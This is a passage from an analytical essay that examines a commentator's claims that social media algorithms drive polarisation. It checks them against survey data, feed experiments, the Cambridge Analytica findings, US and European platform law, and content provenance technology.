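Other models produce similar divisions through different mechanisms. In Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow's *Knowledge through social networks* (2024), simulated people who want only to be accurate still polarise, because they judge a source's reliability partly by whether it agrees with what they already believe. Coscia and Rossi (2022), in *How minimizing conflicts could lead to polarization on social media*, find that users and news sources can increase polarisation by trying to avoid conflict. Petter Törnberg's model, described in Tech Policy Press' *Model Suggests Digital Media Contributing to “Maelstrom” of Societal Division*, is the most direct rival to Smith's account because it attributes division mainly to contact between people rather than separation between groups. In it, digital media bring people into contact with strangers far outside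 their local circle, until their separate disagreements line up along party lines.

### Facebook in 2016

Smith said in the 2020 interview that he believed half of Americans got their news "entirely from Facebook" during the 2016 election. This is wrong, and his account of the election depends on it. Pew Research Center's *News Use Across Social Media Platforms 2016* (2016) surveyed 4,654 American adults early that year and found that 66% of Facebook's users got news there, or 44% of all adults. "Half" is therefore close only to the share of adults who got any news on Facebook. Only 18% of adults often got news from social media of any kind. Television led the whole internet as a frequent source of news by 19 percentage points, according to Pew figures reprinted by YubaNet.

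Few people rely on a single feed. In *Echo Chambers and Filter Bubbles Don't Reflect Our Media Environment*, a research review for the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, Dubois and Renna (2023) concluded that neither metaphor describes most people's experience well. They do cite experiments in which YouTube's recommendations became narrower and more extreme the longer someone followed them. But the people most likely to follow them that far were usually drawn to extreme ideas already.

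### Cambridge Analytica

Smith's example of outside exploitation, Cambridge Analytica, is no better supported. The company used Facebook data that an app developer had harvested from users and their friends, and it worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. The breach itself was real. Silicon UK's *Cambridge Analytica Not Involved In Brexit Vote, Watchdog Concludes* says it affected 87 million people, mostly in the United States, and reports that Facebook had to pay a $5 billion fine there. Smith urged everyone to watch *The Great Hack*, a Netflix documentary about the scandal.

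Two months after his interview, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2020) sent a parliamentary committee the conclusions of its three-year investigation. BNN Bloomberg's *Cambridge Analytica Wasn't Involved in Brexit Campaign, ICO Says* reported that the ICO had found no involvement by Cambridge Analytica in the Brexit referendum beyond some initial inquiries, and that the harvested data was about American voters. The commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, described the firm's methods as mainly "well recognised processes using commonly available technology" (International Institute of Communications, *No evidence that Cambridge Analytica misused data*, 2020). The ICO also found that some of the firm's staff doubted the reliability of those methods.

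This was not an acquittal, though some newspapers treated it as one. Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2020) objected that Denham had written a letter of limited scope, not an official report, and that well-informed critics had never alleged a connection with the Leave campaigns. The American account is also incomplete. A US Senate committee complained that it could not obtain the firm's internal communications, which the British authorities had seized, but Denham told a House of Commons committee that the senators had never asked her office for them.

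Cambridge Analytica wanted to exploit Facebook's data, but nobody has shown that it changed many votes. Smith's claim was more modest than the documentary's. He said the firm was possible only because people now talk to each other through algorithms, which could be true even if its product barely worked.

### Experiments on real feeds

The best way to test the loop is to change people's feeds at random and see whether they become more or less divided. In the largest early experiments, academics worked with Facebook's owner, Meta, during the 2020 American election. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues gave some Facebook and Instagram users a feed with the newest posts first, instead of the usual ranking. These users spent much less time on the platforms, but after three months their polarisation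 had not changed significantly. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), Nyhan, Settle and colleagues cut what users saw from like-minded sources by about a third. This had no measurable effect on any of eight political attitudes.

These results count against Smith's claim that personalised news divides its readers, but he has a reasonable reply. On his blog he describes "a networked effect", in which each person's feed shapes what others see. An experiment that changes one user's feed but not their friends' feeds would miss most of that effect. Three months is also short compared with the years these users had already spent on Facebook.

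In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) describe later experiments on X, formerly Twitter, that did not need the company's help. During the 2024 campaign, they used a browser extension to move posts expressing partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes up or down in people's feeds. After ten days, users shown less of this content felt warmer toward the other party, and those shown more felt colder, by just over 2 points on a 100-point scale. The change is small, but Americans' feelings have typically taken about three years to shift that much. This supports Smith's claim that feeds divide people by aggravating their emotions.

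*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) compared X's own ranking with a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching the algorithm on or off did not significantly change how people felt about the two parties. But those who switched it on moved to the right on several issues, and became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues Republicans care about. Switching it off did not have the opposite effect. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following those activists after switching it off.

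*The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram before the 2020 US Election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) tests the last step of the loop, in which outsiders exploit the divisions. The researchers removed political advertisements from some users' feeds for six weeks and detected no effect on polarisation, turnout or opinions of the candidates.

| Experiment | Users | Change to the feed | Effect on polarisation | Step of the loop tested |
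|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | 23,391 on Facebook, 21,373 on Instagram | Newest posts first | None detected | Algorithms choose the news |
| Nyhan and colleagues | 23,377 on Facebook | A third less from like-minded sources | None detected | Each group sees its own news |
| Piccardi and colleagues | 1,256 on X | More or less partisan hostility | Just over 2 points out of 100 | Feeds aggravate emotions |
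| Gauthier and colleagues | 4,965 on X | Algorithm on or off | None detected, but a shift to the right when switched on | Algorithms choose the news, and users' responses reinforce it |
| Allcott and colleagues | 36,906 on Facebook, 25,925 on Instagram | No political advertisements | None detected | Outsiders exploit the divisions |

The 2026 result comes closest to showing a feedback loop, since the algorithm changed whom people followed and those changes lasted after it was turned off. But the algorithm pushed people in one direction, whereas the loop Smith describes should drive the two sides apart.

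## What he asks of governments, companies and users

In 2020 a host of The Purple Principle asked Smith what businesses or governments could do to get people out of their echo chambers. Smith first said that Facebook, Twitter and "to some extent Google" are media companies and that governments should therefore regulate them as such.

### Regulating Facebook like a broadcaster

Smith thinks it matters that a post is "being sent to lots of people", not who wrote it. This is his answer to the usual objection that these companies only carry what their users write. His test would cover a viral post but not a family's group chat, which seems sensible.

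American law takes the opposite approach. Since 1996, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act has stopped courts from treating an online service as the publisher of its users' posts, however many people see them. Congress would have to change that before Facebook could be as liable as a newspaper for what it carries. But a company liable for billions of posts would probably delete anything doubtful, including a lot that was true. Smith doesn't mention Section 230 in the interview, or say what his media rules would require.

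In the interview, when a host remarked that ABC can't broadcast overt hate speech on its nightly news, Smith replied, "Exactly, exactly." But no American law forbids hate speech as such. ABC keeps it off the air because of its own standards and its advertisers. The comparison works better in Britain, where Smith lives, because the regulator Ofcom bars broadcasters from airing hate speech unless the context justifies it.

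The other hint is that he regrets the end of the Fairness Doctrine, which the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) adopted in 1949. It required licensed radio and television stations to cover controversial issues of public importance and present contrasting views on them. Smith says it demanded a diversity of opinions "on every licensed broadcast", but a station could air opposing views in a different programme. The Supreme Court upheld the doctrine in 1969, on the grounds that there were too few frequencies for everyone who wanted one. The FCC abandoned it in 1987, the year President Reagan vetoed a bill to make it law.

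"I defy anyone to say that the outcome has been positive," Smith says of the Fairness Doctrine's repeal in 1987. Opponents of the doctrine disagree, arguing that it discouraged stations from covering controversy at all, since airing one side created a duty to air the other. Political talk radio grew rapidly after the repeal, and Rush Limbaugh's conservative show went national the following year. Americans therefore got more political argument on the radio but less of the mixing of views that Smith values. Restoring the doctrine would probably not affect Fox News and MSNBC, his main examples of division, because cable channels need no broadcast licence.

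### The free speech objection

A Fairness Doctrine for social media would very likely be unconstitutional in the United States. The 1969 reasoning relied on a shortage of broadcast frequencies, so it does not apply to the internet. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that limited how large platforms could moderate posts. It sent both cases back to the lower courts for fuller analysis. But the majority also explained that a platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts by its own standards, much as a newspaper editor does. A government may not override those choices just to get a better balance of opinion.

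Calling Facebook a media company makes this problem worse for Smith. The more Facebook resembles a newspaper, the stronger its claim to a newspaper's freedom to choose what it prints. The US Supreme Court upheld that freedom in 1974, when it struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had criticised.

His remark about Facebook's feed that "there is no editor per se", only "the curation of algorithms", is more useful to his case. The majority in *Moody* did not decide how the law should treat a feed that responds solely to users' behaviour and applies none of the company's own standards. If nobody is expressing a view by ranking posts that way, a law about the ranking may not restrict anyone's speech. Most real feeds, however, both promote posts that attract clicks and demote posts that break the company's rules.

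The best reply to the objection is therefore a law that leaves the company's feed alone but requires the company to offer a second, unpersonalised one. Such a law favours no viewpoint, and American courts are usually more lenient with laws of that kind. In 1997, for example, the Supreme Court allowed Congress to make cable companies carry local television stations. A platform could still complain that the government was forcing it to publish a feed it did not want, and the Supreme Court has not settled that question.

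### News you don't usually want

Smith makes a similar suggestion to the companies. He would like them to "start investigating" a less personalised service, run for the public's benefit, that shows people news they "don't usually want."

This would probably cost the companies money, since people spent less time on the newest-first feeds in the 2020 election experiment. On Facebook, those feeds also contained more from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences, as Smith would want, but more from untrustworthy sources. Without personalised ranking, somebody would still have to act as editor and choose the unwanted news, and a company that did this for a whole country would have enormous influence.

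The European Union already requires part of what Smith wants. Since August 2023, its Digital Services Act has made platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU offer a version of each recommendation system that does not use profiling. Profiling means the automated analysis of personal data to assess or predict things such as a person's interests or behaviour. The alternative version typically shows the newest posts from accounts the user follows, or videos popular in their country.

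The option of a chronological feed does not fully provide the public service Smith asks for, because people who follow only those they agree with will still see one-sided views. It also doesn't help people who never find it. In October 2025, after a complaint from the digital-rights group Bits of Freedom, a Dutch court ordered Meta to make the option easier to reach and to stop its apps from switching people back to the profiled feed.

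Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 works differently. Carnegie UK (2023), a foundation that says it created the approach behind the Act, described it as a statutory duty of care that "focuses on systems and processes". Ofcom enforces the Act by examining how a company designs and runs its service rather than ruling on individual posts. That suits Smith's diagnosis better than broadcasting rules would, because he doubts that any of the big companies is "deeply evil" and thinks the trouble lies in the goals people have programmed into them. But the Act is mainly about illegal content and harm to children, and it gives adults no right to a feed without profiling. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue, and critics say the threat of such fines will encourage companies to remove lawful posts.

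In his 2019 post on Trump's AI initiative, Smith also called on engineers to build algorithms that promote "true diversity instead of polarization", though he did not describe one. Community Notes, the system X uses to attach corrections to misleading posts, is a good candidate. Volunteers write the notes and rate each other's, and a note normally appears only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. To determine this, the program represents each rater with little more than two numbers, one for how generous their ratings are and one for which side they tend to take. This drastic simplification helps it find what opponents agree on, which fits poorly with Smith's theory that simplification is the source of the trouble.

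He also suggested that the industry bring women back into computing, which he called vital for "less prejudiced computing". By his figures, women's share of computer science graduates fell from about 40% in the late 1980s to 18% by 2019. There are good reasons to reverse that decline, but a more varied group of programmers would not remove the prejudice if it comes from simplification itself.

### Advice for users

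When Smith got his first job, his father told him, "don't send me memos." Smith took this to mean that communication becomes more dangerous the further it gets from a face-to-face conversation. A memo is easy to misread and a tweet is worse. His advice to social media users is to put back some of what the screen takes away:

- Read an article before sharing it, because the headline may be misleading.
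- Add a detailed comment of your own instead of just pressing "like".
- Find out who wrote what you share.
- Unblock people you blocked only because their opinions didn't fit yours.

The first takes a few minutes per article, and companies can encourage it cheaply. In June 2020, two months before the interview came out, Twitter began testing a prompt that asked people whether they wanted to read an article before reposting it. The company reported that people who saw the prompt opened articles 40% more often.

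A thoughtful rebuttal in the comments may push the post it criticises to more people, because Facebook's ranking has given comments more weight than likes. Knowing who the author is doesn't guarantee quality, since Limbaugh's listeners knew who he was.

Smith admits that unblocking people is controversial, and he makes an exception for trolls and people who are dangerously offensive. He argues that reconnecting with someone lets information flow "beyond you", to your friends and theirs. This argument comes from his network model, which leaves out the possibility that hearing from opponents hardens people's views, as it did for Republicans in the Twitter experiment by Bail and colleagues. People who attract a lot of abuse also have more to lose by unblocking others.

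In 2018, when Facebook asked its users to accept new terms, Smith urged them to refuse every optional use of their data, including data about their religion, politics and face. He thought this would help everyone by making it harder for Facebook to sort people into categories. Refusing would have limited some targeting, but Facebook could still have ranked posts by what each person clicked on. Smith conceded that refusing would not solve all the problems of "profit driven social media companies".

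### Why aircraft have different kinds of backup

Smith does not expect any single remedy to work. He told The Purple Principle that no simplified strategy can govern a society indefinitely, and compared politics to aircraft design. Engineers often back up a hydraulic system with an electrical and a mechanical one, so that a fault they missed in the first is unlikely to exist in the others.

The engineering is sound. If each of three systems fails on one flight in 1,000 and their failures are independent, all three will fail together on one flight in a billion. If the systems are instead identical and one failure in ten comes from a flaw that disables all three, they will fail together about once in 10,000 flights, only ten times less often than a single system. In 1989 a United Airlines DC-10 lost all three hydraulic systems when its tail engine broke apart and the debris cut the lines. The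 crash landing in Sioux City, Iowa, killed 112 people.

Variety in backups is not enough if the people who must step in don't understand the system they are backing up. A blog post that Smith wrote after the two Boeing 737 Max crashes illustrates the problem. Software on the plane could push its nose down based on a single sensor, and Boeing had left the software out of the flight crew's manual. A human pilot is a very different kind of backup from a computer, but the crew of the first plane to crash had not been told about the software.

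Smith says only that a similar philosophy "probably" holds for politics. Constitutions use it to some extent, since courts, elected legislatures and a free press tend to make different mistakes. But an aircraft's three systems move the same rudder and everyone on board wants to land safely, while people in politics disagree about goals. Policies also interfere with each other, unlike idle backups. For example, a law that punishes platforms for leaving up harmful posts will clash with one that punishes them for taking down opinions. The analogy is a good reason not to rely on one remedy, but it is no help in choosing which ones to combine.

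It supports offering an unpersonalised feed alongside the personalised one rather than in place of it. If everyone relied on a single national feed, one bad editorial decision would mislead the whole country.

### Pictures of things that never happened

In the second half of his Big Issue article, Smith turns from faces to faked images. Google had altered his holiday photo without being asked, and it now advertises a similar feature, Best Take, on its Pixel phones.

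Smith feared that manipulated images would either impose "a common, centrally dictated perspective" or split people into groups who could not agree on what had happened. He predicted that technology for tracing the source of news would soon extend to pictures and video. Since any source could still lie, he wrote that "human trust may be the only solution" and thought people would also need institutions with regulated standards, such as those of journalism.

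He was right about the technology. The leading standard is Content Credentials, from a coalition that Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others formed in 2021. A camera or editing program attaches a cryptographically signed record of an image's origin and edits. If anyone alters the image without updating the record, the two no longer match. By 2026 Leica, Sony, Nikon and Canon had added the system to some of their cameras, and Google had built it into the Pixel 10.

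Most pictures never had a record, and many websites and apps remove it on upload, so its absence proves nothing. A California law passed in 2025 requires large platforms to show users this kind of information from January 2027. Signatures can also be wrong. In 2025 a photographer found a way to make a Nikon camera sign an image it had not taken, and Nikon revoked all the certificates it had issued.

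Even a perfect signature shows only who vouches for a picture, not whether the photographer staged the scene or the caption is true. Smith's argument for trustworthy institutions therefore holds up well, but he doesn't explain how they would win back people who distrust them. Trust in the American news media is sharply divided by party, so a newspaper's signature will reassure mainly the people who already trust the paper. Regulating journalistic standards also gives governments some power over the press, which may worsen the distrust.

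### From regulation to self-government

Smith's next job was more about helping companies than regulating them. When Digital Catapult appointed him in 2021, he said he wanted to create "more AI for good", meaning economic value as well as benefits to society. He oversaw Machine Intelligence Garage, a programme that offered start-ups free computing power and advice. According to Digital Catapult's own history, the programme supported more than 150 companies and provided computing worth £7.2 million before it closed in 2023.

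Digital Catapult had an ethics committee before Smith was involved. The Oxford philosopher Luciano Floridi was its first chair, and it had one group to develop principles and another to work directly with start-ups. Digital Catapult's *Ethics Framework* (2021) has seven concepts, each with practical questions for a company to ask itself. The questions make developers think about a particular product, which fits Smith's dislike of simple rules, but a company can answer them badly and still go ahead with the product. There is no record of what Smith changed in the framework.

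His public statements from this period put more faith in the industry. In November 2022, shortly before giving the keynote at AI Con, a conference in Belfast, he said AI was becoming "permanent social infrastructure" and that "the onus is on us, as an industry to self-govern", according to Sync NI's *The era of AI appraisal*, which reprints a press release. In Brown O'Connor's *AI Con returns to examine application of Artificial Intelligence across society* (2022), he called collaboration the best way for the sector to act ethically.

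This is very different from his 2020 call for governments to regulate Facebook, though it does not flatly contradict it. In 2020 he was talking about social media, and in 2022 he was talking about AI in general, on behalf of an organisation that helps companies adopt it. He may well have wanted both. But the reason he gave supports government regulation. Governments regulate water and electricity, rather than leaving that to the suppliers, precisely because these services are permanent infrastructure.

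He still held his older views. In the same statement he described AI as reasoning about people in categories and quantities, with "immediate and impactful real-world effects". Irish Tech News' *Leading AI conference taking place in Belfast today* (2022) reports that his keynote was about the mistaken belief that technology is apolitical and amoral, which he had held as a student.

The following January, Digital Catapult (2023) announced seven new start-ups, and Smith said that ethical and responsible adoption would need to be "inherent in each and every product". One of the seven, FARx, makes software that continuously checks the faces and voices of people working from home. It confirms that employees are who they claim to be, unlike the police use Smith had criticised in The Big Issue, which searches for a suspect. But employees may find it hard to refuse these checks, and Smith did not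 discuss that in his brief comment.

### Generative AI and the boardroom

Smith gave his Belfast keynote on 1 December 2022, the day after OpenAI released ChatGPT. His latest known public statement on AI is his comment on the start-ups six weeks later, in which he does not mention chatbots. There are no known statements by him from 2022 to 2026 on generative AI, the Digital Services Act, the Online Safety Act or the EU's AI Act.

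We and AI, the charity Smith helped to found, has been more vocal. Its founder, Tania Duarte, wants Britain to quickly adopt a public education strategy for AI. Duarte and Kherroubi Garcia argue in *We must act on AI literacy to protect public power* that technology companies should help with the strategy but not dictate it. Smith might well like this idea, but he has not published a view on it.

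Speakers Associates lists generative AI among Smith's topics but does not quote him on it. On its page advertising him, the agency promises boards and executives specific questions to put to their data scientists and suppliers, and a sense of where AI is creating "exposure", meaning risk to the company. The questions could also protect the public if they lead a firm to fix or drop a bad system. The agency calls Smith "a voice that does not sell the technology", which is an odd description given the page's long list of organisations for which he has built it.
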